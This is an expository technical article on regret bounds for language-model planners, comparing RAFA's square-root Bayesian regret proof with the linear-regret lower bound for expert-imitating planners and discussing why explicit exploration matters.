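# Regret analyses of LLM planners and the need for explicit exploration

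## What an LLM planner is and how regret measures it

An LLM planner is a large language model that chooses an agent's next action or subgoal from a prompt containing the history so far. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so anything the agent learns during that time has to reach the model through the prompt. Regret is the usual measure of a learner's performance in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act for reward in an unfamiliar environment. It is the total reward an optimal policy would have earned minus the total reward the agent earned over the same period.

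Two theoretical results about the regret of LLM planners appear to conflict. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, proved that the loss of their agent, RAFA, grows only with the square root of time if the model predicts as a Bayesian statistician would and some further conditions hold. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Actions*, proved that a planner that imitates experts without exploring can lose reward in proportion to time. Whether the results really conflict depends a good deal on what "environment", "prior" and "regret" mean in each paper.

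### The agent loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a run of such an agent on a household task in ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a home. The agent issues short commands and reads short descriptions in reply. In a room with two desks, six drawers and six shelves, it must use a desk lamp to examine a mug. The model first writes a thought (find a mug, then find a lamp, start with the drawers). It then issues a command, reads the reply, and continues from the prompt, which now includes this exchange. After the drawers, it goes to desk 1, and the reply lists a mug and a desk lamp there. It takes the mug, moves to desk 2, tries twice to use a lamp that is not there, and fails the task.

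The program now asks the model for a written reflection on the failed trial and adds it to the next prompt, without changing the network's weights. The model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the agent picked up the mug first again on the second trial. But the model also noted that the lamp is on desk 1. With that information, the agent went straight to the desk, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

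*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for the inner loop, in which a frozen model mixes written thoughts with actions and observations. *Reflexion* added a slower outer loop that carries written lessons from one trial to the next.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the combination, putting a ReAct actor inside a Reflexion loop with room for three reflections. Researchers disagree about how much the written thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task. This dispute matters less for a regret analysis, because regret depends only on the agent's actions and not on the reasoning behind them.

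### States, actions and what the agent cannot see

Theorists model the loop as a Markov decision process. A state s is the full situation, such as where every object lies, which drawers are open, and what the agent is holding. An action a is a command such as "take mug 1". The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s, a) scores each step, for instance 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average.

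The household agent reads a description of the desk in front of it but never sees the state itself, so the contents of a closed drawer stay hidden. In this setting, which theorists call partially observed, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. A sensible policy has to use the whole history, since an observation from ten steps ago may be the only clue to where the lamp is. Yao and colleagues define the agent's context as this history, the sequence of all observations and actions so far.

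The agent may also not know the rules by which the world responds, which last longer than the current state. The latent environment, written z or θ, is the unknown fact that determines those rules. In ALFWorld, each new trial resets the room to the same layout, so the lamp's starting place is part of z, and a lesson about it stays true. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, θ determines the transition probabilities and the rewards, and the agent sees the full state. The analysis by He and colleagues divides the agent into a Planner (the language model), an Actor that carries out subgoals such as "grasp the teapot" with skills it already has, and a Reporter that describes the result in words. Their z covers both the physical world and the Actor's skill, because the Planner knows neither beforehand.

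### Prior, posterior and the prompt

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability P(z) for each candidate environment, and revises it as data D come in. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability, the posterior:

P(z | D) ∝ P(z) · L(D | z)

Here L(D | z) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if z were the true environment. Suppose the learner believes there is a 50% chance that a lamp is on desk 1, a 30% chance that it is on desk 2 and a 20% chance that it is on a shelf. It looks at desk 2 and finds no lamp. The likelihood of this observation is zero if the lamp is on desk 2 and one otherwise, so the probability of desk 2 falls to zero and the other two rescale to about 71% for desk 1 and 29% for the shelf.

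Nobody programs this rule into a language model. The case for thinking that something like it happens anyway comes from in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Shown that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", though no one trained it on a name-to-nationality task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the documents in the training data. Each has a hidden concept: a short biography, say, usually moves from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can apply the same inference to a prompt. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

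P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, or becomes an integral if they form a continuous range. Statisticians call this kind of prediction Bayesian model averaging. As examples accumulate, the weight P(concept | prompt) concentrates on the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved this for stylised training text, a model that fits that text exactly, and concepts different enough to tell apart. Whether large commercial models do the same with an agent's history is an empirical question.

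Theorists of LLM planners apply the same idea, with the latent environment in place of the concept. The record of actions and results is the evidence, and pretraining supplies the prior. The approach is attractive because a model trained on many descriptions of homes should start by assigning a high probability to lamps being on desks.

### Regret

Write J(π, z) for the value of policy π over one episode in environment z, π⋆ for the best policy in that environment, and πₜ for the policy the agent follows in episode t. Leaving aside that the task may change from one episode to the next, He and colleagues define regret after T episodes as

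Reg(T, z) = Σ E[ J(π⋆, z) − J(πₜ, z) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

where E averages over the luck in the agent's own history. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to T, and sublinear if it grows more slowly, so that the average loss per episode goes to zero.

The difference grows with the number of episodes. An agent that loses 0.5 per episode has lost 50 after 100 episodes and 5,000 after 10,000. An agent whose total loss equals the square root of T has lost 10 and then 100, so its average loss per episode has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, while the first agent's is still 0.5. Real bounds also include constants, which can matter for many episodes. A bound of 20√T, for example, would exceed the first agent's total loss until episode 1,600.

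Liu and colleagues measure regret differently. Their T is the number of single steps, and their agent never resets. At each step, they compare the discounted reward the optimal policy would collect from the agent's current state with the discounted reward the agent's current policy would collect from there. (Discounting means that later rewards count for less.) An agent that locks itself out of the room therefore incurs regret when its policy leads it out of the door, but it has zero regret afterwards if no policy could get it back in. This does not arise for He and colleagues, who start every episode afresh.

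The other difference is about which environment the agent faces. Bayesian regret averages over environments drawn from the prior:

BayesReg(T) = Σ P(z) · Reg(T, z), summed over all candidate environments z

Worst-case regret, also called frequentist regret, is Reg(T, z) in one fixed environment, however improbable that environment is under the prior. Liu et al. bound Bayesian regret. He et al. bound worst-case regret, which they describe as harder to control and closer to applications.

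When the list of environments is fixed and finite, a sublinear bound on Bayesian regret gives a sublinear bound on regret in every environment with positive prior probability. Regret is never negative, so no single term P(z) Reg(T, z) in the Bayesian sum can exceed the total, and Reg(T, z) is at most BayesReg(T) / P(z). This bound is weak when P(z) is small. For example, if the Bayesian regret is √T and an environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound for that environment is 1,000√T. If an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, its regret is at most T anyway, so the bound adds no restriction until T passes one million. When the list of environments grows with T, a sublinear Bayesian bound can fail to give a sublinear bound for each environment. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that Bayesian guarantees hold in expectation over the prior, so the algorithm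 can still learn slowly in hard cases.

A further problem with language models is that nobody can write down the prior. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, remark that the learner has to know the prior, since otherwise the Bayesian problem is no different from the worst-case one. A Bayesian guarantee for an LLM planner is therefore about as good as the match between the prior the model learned in pretraining and the environments where people deploy it.

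### Exploring and exploiting

An agent learns only about the actions it takes. It exploits when it takes the action that looks best now, and explores when it takes a different one for the information it may provide. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) covers the simplest version of this choice, the bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward.

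Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better by 0.25 on average. A greedy agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, its one try of the second action gives 0, and the agent never takes that action again. This outcome alone adds about T/16 to the expected loss over T rounds, or 625 over 10,000 rounds. The agent gets stuck because it sees only the reward of the action it takes. If it saw both actions' rewards in every round, greedy choice would work well.

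Correct Bayesian updating does not fix this by itself. Suppose the agent knows that the first action pays 0.5, and believes the second is equally likely to pay 1 with probability 3/4 or with probability 1/4. It tries the second action once and gets nothing. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the better case from 1/2 to 1/4, so the second action's expected payment is now 0.375. An agent that maximises its expected reward in the current round therefore takes the first action. Since it already knows what that action pays, its posterior doesn't change, and it makes the same choice forever. Even averaged over the prior, the loss is linear in the number of rounds T, at roughly T/32 or more.

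An agent that also took into account what it could learn would try again, because a second attempt loses 0.125 on average but might gain 0.25 in every later round. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this fully Bayesian approach as computationally intractable, and practitioners mostly use simpler rules.

**ε-greedy choice** usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. The random picks guarantee that no action's estimate stays wrong forever. They also add up to εT to the total regret, so a constant ε gives linear regret again, and ε has to shrink as the horizon T grows. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with the right rate, regret grows as T to the power 2/3, up to a logarithmic factor. The method's weakness is that it keeps trying actions the data have already ruled out.

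**Optimism** adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. The agent then takes the action with the highest sum. It loses little if that action is good, and each try of a bad action shrinks its bonus, so the agent cannot repeat the same mistake often. In the bandit problem, this reduces regret to about √(AT), where A is the number of actions, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

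**Posterior sampling**, or Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts optimally for it. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths describe a repeated cycle of sampling an environment, following its best policy for an episode, and updating the posterior. After the failed try in the example above, the agent would draw the good possibility one time in four, so it would try the second action again before long. In a bandit problem with A actions and T rounds, the method's Bayesian regret is at most √(AT log A). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 118, compared with more than 300 for the greedy Bayesian agent. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) extends the square-root rate to Markov decision processes.

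These rules come from a tradition in which the learner starts out knowing almost nothing, but a language model starts out knowing a great deal, and in some tasks it gets the information it needs without seeking it. Shinn and colleagues found that their Reflexion agent coped in ALFWorld, where the replies show which actions are available. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site that calls for varied search queries, they stopped after four trials on 100 tasks because the agent showed no sign of improving. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that need much diversity and exploration. Foster and Rakhlin think it is unclear what role deliberate exploration will play once systems build on powerful pretrained models. It remains an open question whether a model that knows a great deal, and updates on its prompt, still needs a rule that makes it explore.

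## The proof that planning with an LLM's world model has square-root regret

RAFA, the agent of Liu and colleagues, has no rule that makes it explore. It predicts where its actions would lead, plans for the highest reward it can foresee, and acts on the plan. The greedy Bayesian agent in the two-action example worked in much the same way, and its losses grew in proportion to time. A proof of a square-root bound for RAFA therefore has to rule out such cases, and this one does so with an assumption about how the agent's own experience relates to the optimal policy.

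### Planning far ahead and acting once

RAFA keeps a memory buffer of the states, actions and rewards so far, and includes it in the prompts of three copies of a language model, called Elite, Model and Critic. To plan its next action, the agent has Elite propose a few actions for the current state and Model predict the state each would lead to. It repeats this from the predicted states until it reaches a set depth. Critic then estimates the future reward of each resulting path. The agent takes the first action of the path with the highest estimate, discards the rest, stores the result in the buffer and plans again from the new state.

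Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop with Game of 24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. Given 2, 5, 8 and 11, RAFA first computes 11 − 5 = 6, which leaves 2, 6 and 8. It then plans 2 × 2 = 4 followed by 4 × 6 = 24, and plays the first of these. The game rejects the move because there is only one 2. RAFA writes a note about the repeated 2 into its buffer, so a single rejected move is enough to correct the language model's mistake about the rules. It then plans again and finds 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24.

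### Why the plan takes in new evidence only now and then

RAFA adds new results to its buffer immediately but plans from the buffer as it stood at the last refresh. A refresh happens after an unexpected reward in Game of 24, after 20 consecutive failed steps in ALFWorld, and after a wrong prediction in tic-tac-toe.

For the proof, Liu and colleagues base the condition for refreshing on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about the environment θ. If n environments are equally likely, the entropy is log n, using the natural logarithm. The agent refreshes once Hₜ, the entropy of the posterior at step t, has fallen by more than log 2 since the last refresh. A drop of log 2 is one bit of information, the amount an agent gains by ruling out half of a set of equally likely candidates.

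The threshold keeps refreshes rare. Each refresh can make the planner's value estimates jump by an amount the proof bounds by 4L, where L is an upper limit on the sum of a reward and a value. If an agent refreshed at every one of T steps, these bounds would add up to 4LT, which is linear in time. Under the entropy condition, the number of stretches between refreshes is at most about 1 + (H₀ − H_T)/log 2. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely candidates has ten bits to learn, so it has at most 11 stretches, however long it runs.

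An agent that refreshed too rarely would have the opposite problem and act on outdated beliefs. The threshold limits how outdated those beliefs can get, but only in environments that meet a regularity condition, one of the theorem's four assumptions.

### What the theorem assumes

Posterior alignment is the assumption that the language model forecasts exactly as a Bayesian would. For every buffer D, state s and action a,

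P_LLM(s′, r | D, s, a) = P_post(s′, r | D, s, a)

Liu and colleagues point out that assuming the model is aligned is not the same as assuming it makes good decisions. An aligned model still needs a planner that looks beyond the immediate reward, and steps in the real environment to reduce its uncertainty. Experiments are needed to test whether actual language models forecast this way.

Bayesian model averaging follows in three lines. By the rules of probability, an exact Bayesian forecast averages over the candidate environments, and so does the aligned model's:

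P_LLM(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(θ | D) · P_θ(s′ | s, a)

r_LLM(s, a) = Σ P(θ | D) · r_θ(s, a)

Now take any estimate V of how much reward each state promises, weight it by the discount factor γ, and add the two lines:

r_LLM(s, a) + γ · E_LLM[V(s′)] = Σ P(θ | D) · ( r_θ(s, a) + γ · E_θ[V(s′)] )

The expression in brackets is a one-step forecast of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The language model's one-step forecast is thus the average of the forecasts for all candidate environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. We call an environment that behaves as the language model forecasts the "averaged model".

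Liu and colleagues also analyze the case where alignment holds only approximately. If the model fits N pretraining samples as well as possible, and those samples cover every situation the agent will meet, the regret has an extra term of order T/√N. For a given model N is fixed, so this term is linear in T, since a small but persistent forecasting error can reduce the reward slightly at every step. The term stays within the square-root rate only if the pretraining data grow at least in proportion to the length of the run.

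The planner returns a policy and an estimated value for each state and action. The second assumption is that these values differ from the averaged model's one-step forecasts by at most a fixed amount, called the planning error.

Concentrability is the third. Let eₜ(s, a) be the difference between the averaged model's one-step forecast and the correct one, given the planner's value estimates at step t. Concentrability compares this error at the agent's current state and action with the error along the path that the optimal policy π⋆ would take from there. On average over the T steps, it requires

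E[ (mean of eₜ(s, π⋆(s))² along the optimal path) / eₜ(sₜ, aₜ)² ] ≤ κ²

for some finite number κ. States further along the path count for less, because of discounting. If κ is small, an agent that forecasts well where it goes also forecasts well where it ought to go. The agent's own behaviour determines the denominator, so nobody can work out κ from the environment alone.

The regularity condition limits how quickly an observation can lose its value. Write I(s, a | D) for the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall if it takes action a in state s, given the buffer D. Suppose the entropy has fallen by no more than log 2 between an earlier buffer D₁ and a later one D₂. Then for every state and action,

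I(s, a | D₁) ≤ 4 · (regularity coefficient) · I(s, a | D₂)

RAFA can fail without this condition. Suppose there are six identical buttons, one of which pays 1 at every press while the others never pay. The agent presses the first button and gets nothing. The entropy of its belief about which button pays falls from log 6 to log 5, a drop of 0.18, which is less than the log 2 (0.69) needed to trigger a refresh. The agent therefore keeps planning as if the first button had a one-in-six chance of paying, and it presses that button forever.

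In this example, the forecasts are exactly Bayesian, the planner is exact, and concentrability holds with κ² = 21, but regret is still linear with probability 5/6. No finite regularity coefficient exists, because pressing the same button a second time gives no information. Noisy outcomes avoid this problem because repeating an action then continues to give information. Refreshing after every surprise also avoids it, and the implemented agent did this in Game of 24.

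### The bound, term by term

Under these assumptions Liu and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 5.7, that Bayesian regret after T steps is at most a constant times

[ (κ + 1) · L · √(G · T) + (planning error) · T + L · G ] / (1 − γ)

Here G = E[H₀ − H_T] is the expected fall in entropy over the whole run, or how much the agent learns in total.

The first term sets the square-root rate. Pretraining reduces this term because it leaves the model less to learn. With 32 plausible environments instead of 1,024, G falls by half, but the first term shrinks by only about 30% because G is under the square root.

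The last term accounts for the jumps at refreshes. The discount factor γ affects the bound through both 1/(1 − γ) and L, which grows with γ because an agent that looks further ahead has larger values to misjudge. With rewards between 0 and 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the first term about 90-fold.

The middle term grows linearly in T unless the planning error shrinks as runs get longer. With γ = 0.9, a constant planning error of 0.1 adds 2 to the bound at every step. If the planning error is about 1/√T, the term is of order T/√T = √T, the same as the first term. For a run of 10,000 steps, this means a planning error of about 0.01.

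Value iteration, a standard planning method that applies the one-step forecast repeatedly, reaches the required accuracy in 68 rounds if γ = 0.9 and L = 11. Each fourfold increase in T adds only about seven rounds. But each round must update every state, which is infeasible when states are pieces of text. Tree search avoids that, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In ALFWorld, RAFA searched two steps deep and relied on Critic's estimates for the rest, so the planning error depended largely on their accuracy.

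The proof's constants are large. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, γ = 0.9, exact planning, and both κ and the regularity coefficient set to 1, the bound is roughly 1,640√T + 4,840. An agent in this setting can lose at most 10 per step, so the bound doesn't improve on this trivial limit until about step 28,000. By comparison, RAFA had 20 tries at each Game of 24 puzzle. The theorem is useful for understanding how regret grows in the long run, but provides little information about an agent's first few dozen steps.

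The theorem as Liu and colleagues state it also omits the square root of the regularity coefficient, which appears in the first term in their proof. Their conference version includes the coefficient, but without the square root.

Liu and colleagues' special case, the linear kernel Markov decision process, agrees with the proof. Here θ is a list of d unknown numbers with a Gaussian prior, and the value of the next state is a linear function of θ plus Gaussian noise, so learning about the environment amounts to Bayesian linear regression. They show that, up to logarithms, G grows as d log T and L as √d, and that a regularity coefficient of d/log(1 + d) suffices. Each of the three contributes a factor of √d to the first term. For a given κ and γ, the regret bound is therefore of order √(d³T) up to logarithms, so quadrupling the number of unknowns makes it about eight times as large.

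This can be improved, because a coefficient of 1 is enough. The information gain in this model has the form ½ log(1 + x), and x can shrink at most fourfold between refreshes. Since 1 + 4x is at most (1 + x)⁴, the gain also shrinks at most fourfold. The same proof then gives regret of order d√T.

Concentrability is a bigger problem in the linear case. Under a Gaussian posterior, the error at the agent's own action can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the average of one over its square is infinite. Except in special cases such as d = 1, no finite κ meets the condition as Liu and colleagues write it. A simple repair is to let κ² bound the ratio of the average squared error on the optimal path to the average squared error on the agent's own path. The proof still works with this weaker condition, and κ keeps its meaning.

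### Errors where the agent goes

The regret at step t is V⋆(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ), the optimal policy's value at the current state minus that of the agent's current policy. The planner also produces an estimate, Vₜ(sₜ), of what its plan will earn. The proof puts this estimate in the middle:

V⋆(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ) = [ Vₜ(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ) ] + [ V⋆(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) ]

The first bracket is the plan's estimated reward minus its actual reward. The second is the optimal policy's reward minus the plan's estimated reward.

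If a plan's predicted reward is too high, some of the one-step forecasts behind it must be too high along the path the agent takes under that plan. The proof sums these errors over each stretch between refreshes. Apart from planning error and the jumps at refreshes, the total overestimate is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the forecast errors at the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there.

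Posterior alignment makes it possible to bound these errors. Given the buffer at the last refresh, the true θ is distributed according to the posterior, and the averaged forecast is the mean of the forecasts under that posterior. The expected squared error is therefore the posterior variance of the forecast. This step requires environments to be drawn from the model's prior, which is why the theorem concerns Bayesian regret. The equality is exact at the moment of a refresh, but before the next one, the state the agent has reached already contains information about θ that the proof does not account for.

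The variance can be large only if the agent is about to learn something. When the candidate environments disagree about what will happen next, the outcome helps to tell them apart. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates two measures of the distance between probability distributions, turns this into a bound:

variance of the forecast ≤ 2L² · (information gain)

For example, after 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the next toss gives an information gain of about 0.005. With L = 1, the bound allows a typical forecast error of up to 0.1, and the actual error is about 0.05.

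In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) use the same kind of step to analyze worst-case regret. They show that converting information into error takes a square root because, after N visits to a state and action, the information gain has shrunk like 1/N but the error in the estimated value only like 1/√N.

The expected information gains of all the steps add up to G, the total fall in entropy, so large gains at some steps leave less for the others. A step with expected gain g allows an error of about L√g, so the total error is greatest when the gains are spread evenly over the run. Each of the T steps then has a gain of G/T and an error of about L√(G/T), which adds up to L√(GT) and gives the theorem its square root of time. The regularity condition is needed because the agent forecasts with its beliefs at the last refresh, while each step's gain is measured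 against everything the agent has seen, including what it has seen since that refresh.

### Errors where the agent does not go

The plan's estimate can also fall short of what the optimal policy would earn. The planner always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so a shortfall must come from planning error or from forecasts that underestimate the value of the optimal policy's actions. The information budget does not limit these forecast errors, because it only limits how long an agent can be wrong about options it keeps trying, and the agent may never try the optimal policy's actions.

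The concentrability assumption provides the missing bound. The proof multiplies and divides the error on the optimal path by the error at the agent's own state and action. The assumption bounds the ratio of these errors by κ on average, and the information budget already limits the remaining factor, the error at the agent's own state and action. The second bracket therefore contributes at most about κ times as much as the first, and together they give the factor κ + 1.

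An exploration rule would normally control this shortfall. Optimism, for instance, raises the plan's estimate to at least what the optimal policy would earn on average, apart from planning error, which removes the shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove bounds without κ for two variants of RAFA, one with an optimistic bonus and one with posterior sampling. Nothing in the base algorithm keeps κ small. Its theorem assumes that the agent learns what it needs to know about the optimal policy just by pursuing reward.

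That assumption is reasonable in some tasks. If a language model treats numbers in Game of 24 as reusable, its forecasts will be wrong for both good and bad lines of play, so correcting it on a bad line also improves its forecasts for the good ones. The assumption is much less plausible when the value of the best option depends on a fact that is irrelevant to everything else the agent does.

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, had no κ in its bound. Liu and colleagues had assumed that the language model's predictions follow one environment drawn at random from the posterior. The agent then planned for that environment, so they could analyse RAFA as a form of posterior sampling. The revised version assumes that the predictions average over all candidate environments, which is closer to what next-word training produces under the theory of Xie and colleagues. But an average lacks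 the random variation that leads posterior sampling to explore, so the revised proof needs concentrability to compensate.

### Planning as if there were nothing left to learn

Liu and colleagues describe RAFA as learning and planning in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a framework they take from the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Full planning in this framework treats the agent's knowledge as part of the state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) adds the whole history to the state, so that each possible future includes what the agent will have learned by then. The best policy in this enlarged problem is the best a Bayesian agent can do with its prior. It balances exploring and exploiting without any extra rule, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. *Knowledge is reward* (2021)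 explains that, for learning methods, the value of a situation then depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the state of the world.

RAFA's plans contain no such change in beliefs. RAFA learns from the history and plans with better forecasts after each refresh. Within a plan, however, it keeps using the averaged model from the last refresh, no matter what the agent would see along the way.

Suppose a lever either always works or never works, and both are equally likely. For one pull, the averaged model correctly gives a 1/2 chance of success. The chance that three pulls in a row succeed is also 1/2, because a lever that works once always works. The averaged model gives 1/8 because it treats the pulls as independent.

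This can change what the agent does. Consider an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0.6 per step, or leave permanently through one of two doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step and the other to a room that gives none, and the agent has no idea which is which. Going through a door takes one step and gives no reward. The agent can also knock on the left door, which gives a reward of 0.01 if the better room is behind it and none otherwise.

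With γ = 0.9, staying put forever is worth 6, and picking a door blindly is worth 4.5. Knocking first and then choosing the right door is worth about 8.1, so a Bayes-adaptive planner knocks. In the averaged model, each door still has an even chance of being the right one after the knock. Knocking therefore seems only to delay the income from staying put, with an estimated value of about 5.4, so RAFA stays put. Going straight to the right door would be worth 9 from the same state, so the agent's regret grows by 3 at every step. The theorem does not cover this case because the agent forecasts the result of staying put without error, and so no finite κ exists.

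Other Bayesian methods have the same weakness. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that Bayesian dynamic programming does not explicitly account for posterior uncertainty when it selects actions, so it cannot deliberately choose an action that only provides information. Control as inference treats the choice of actions as Bayesian inference but ignores uncertainty about the model. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that its regret is linear on some problems.

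Estimating the value of information directly takes less computation than full Bayes-adaptive planning. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) gives each action a bonus based on its expected value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain on average from learning the action's true value. In the earlier two-action example, after one failed try, there is a 1/4 chance that the second action is better by 0.25, so perfect information about it is worth 0.0625 in each later round. Another try lowers expected reward by 0.125, a loss that perfect information would make up in two rounds. A single try reveals much less than perfect information, so the measure is an upper limit on what the agent gains from it. Base RAFA has no such bonus.

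## The proof that imitating experts can give linear regret

RAFA uses the language model to predict what would happen after each action, and a planner chooses the action. In the more direct setup that He and colleagues study, the language model proposes the next subgoal. It can do this without estimating rewards, as long as its training data show what experts would do. The researchers prove that an agent that simply follows these proposals can lose reward in proportion to the number of episodes.

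The proof takes only a few lines. Its central example comes from a paper on posterior sampling, which theorists usually consider a form of exploration. An imitator can therefore have linear regret even though it explores, and the proof concerns how fast it does so.

### Planner, Actor and Reporter

An episode begins with a task from a human user, such as moving a teapot from the stove to a shelf. The Planner (the language model) reads the task and names a subgoal. The Actor makes a fixed number of physical movements towards that subgoal and then stops, whether or not it has succeeded. The Reporter's description of the result goes into the prompt, and the Planner names the next subgoal. After a set number of steps, the episode ends and the physical scene resets, but the prompt keeps the record of all earlier episodes.

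If the teapot slips, the Planner cannot distinguish a greasy handle from a weak gripper. Planning does not require this distinction, because the latent environment z includes both the physical world and the Actor's skill. He et al. assume that z comes from a finite list and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the task and the Reporter's description.

In the paper's model of pretraining, nature draws an environment z from the prior for each training sample. A behaviour policy then acts in that environment for several episodes, producing a record of tasks, observations and the policy's own subgoals. At every step, an expert who knows z also writes down the best subgoal, and the language model learns to predict it from the record so far. The expert's subgoals are used only as training targets and never enter the record. The behaviour policy does not know z, so its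 choices give no information about z, although their results do.

For the first part of the analysis, the language model reproduces the probabilities in these data exactly, and the Reporter's descriptions follow the same distribution as in the data. Under this "perfect setting", the law of total probability gives the chance that the model names subgoal g:

P(g | prompt) = Σ P(g | prompt, z) · P(z | prompt), summed over all candidate environments z

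Once z is known, the earlier episodes are irrelevant to the expert, who looks only at the task and the current episode. The first factor is therefore the expert's policy π⋆_z, and the formula becomes

P(g | prompt) = Σ π⋆_z(g | task, current episode) · P(z | prompt)

He and colleagues call this Bayesian aggregated imitation learning, or BAIL. In the earlier lamp example, the learner believed there was a 71% chance that the lamp was on desk 1 and a 29% chance that it was on the shelf. An expert who knew where the lamp was would go straight to it. A BAIL planner therefore goes to desk 1 with probability 71% and to the shelf with probability 29%.

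RAFA averages forecasts over the same posterior and then picks the best action. BAIL averages the experts' choices, so an action that only one improbable expert would pick still has a small chance of being selected. This difference matters a great deal in the hard example.

### One good environment among many

The example has N candidate environments, z₁ to z_N, all equally likely under the prior. Each episode contains one decision between two subgoals, which we can call safe (g₁) and risky (g₂). The safe subgoal pays 0.5 in every environment. The risky subgoal always pays 1 in z₁. In any other environment zᵢ, it pays 1 with probability

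pᵢ = 0.5 · (1 − i/N)

and otherwise 0. (The paper's list of transition probabilities for z₁ contains a misprint, but this is clearly the intended meaning.) Since pᵢ is always below 0.5, the experts for z₂ to z_N choose the safe subgoal. Only the expert for z₁ chooses the risky one.

Suppose the true environment is z₁. Before the first episode the posterior equals the prior, so the imitator picks the risky subgoal with probability 1/N. If it picks the safe one, it gets 0.5. It would get the same reward in every other environment, so the posterior stays uniform, and in the second episode the imitator again picks the risky subgoal with probability 1/N.

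The chance that it picks the safe subgoal in all T episodes is (1 − 1/N)^T. In that case it loses 0.5 each time, or 0.5T in total. Regret is never negative in the remaining cases, so

Reg(T, z₁) ≥ 0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)^T

This is Proposition 4.3 of He and colleagues. If N = T, the last factor approaches 1/e, about 0.37, and the bound is roughly 0.18T, which is linear in T.

The proposition first fixes the number of episodes T and then supplies an environment that is hard for that T. The list of candidates can therefore grow with T, and the linear rate depends on this. With N fixed, the bound rises until T is about N and then falls towards zero, because an imitator is increasingly unlikely to have avoided the risky subgoal the whole time.

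A falling bound does not mean that the regret falls. It only counts runs in which the imitator never tries the risky subgoal, and it ignores what the others have lost. The exact expected regret is not hard to work out. Suppose the imitator has tried the risky subgoal k times in z₁ and received 1 each time. Environment zᵢ would have produced that run of payments with probability pᵢ^k, so relative to z₁ its posterior weight is pᵢ^k. The chance that the imitator picks the risky subgoal in the next episode is therefore

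1 / (1 + Σ pᵢ^k), summed over i = 2, …, N

and it wastes Σ pᵢ^k episodes on average before it does so. Adding these waits over all k gives Σ 1/(1 − pᵢ) wasted episodes in total. Each costs 0.5, and 1 − pᵢ equals (N + i)/(2N), so the expected regret levels off at

Σ N/(N + i), summed over i = 2, …, N

This sum is close to N · ln 2, or about 68 for N = 100. On average, the imitator wastes 99 episodes before it first tries the risky subgoal, 24 more before the second try, 8 more before the third and 3 more before the fourth.

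The table compares the lower bound with the exact expected regret in z₁. The last column gives the regret of an agent that always picks the safe subgoal, which is the largest regret any agent can have here.

| Episodes T | Environments N | Lower bound | Exact expected regret | Most it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 18 | 41 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 184 | 412 | 500 |
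| 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 68 | 500 |

With 100 environments and 1,000 episodes, the bound is almost zero, but the imitator's regret is about 68 and has almost stopped growing. For any fixed list of environments, the regret in this example stays below a constant, which is better than a square-root rate.

Short runs look much worse. After 20 episodes with 100 candidates, the imitator has lost nearly as much as an agent that never takes the risk. Language-model agents often get only a few tries at a task, and many things could be true of an unfamiliar house or website, so the first row of the table may be a better guide for them than the last.

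### The same regret averaged over the prior

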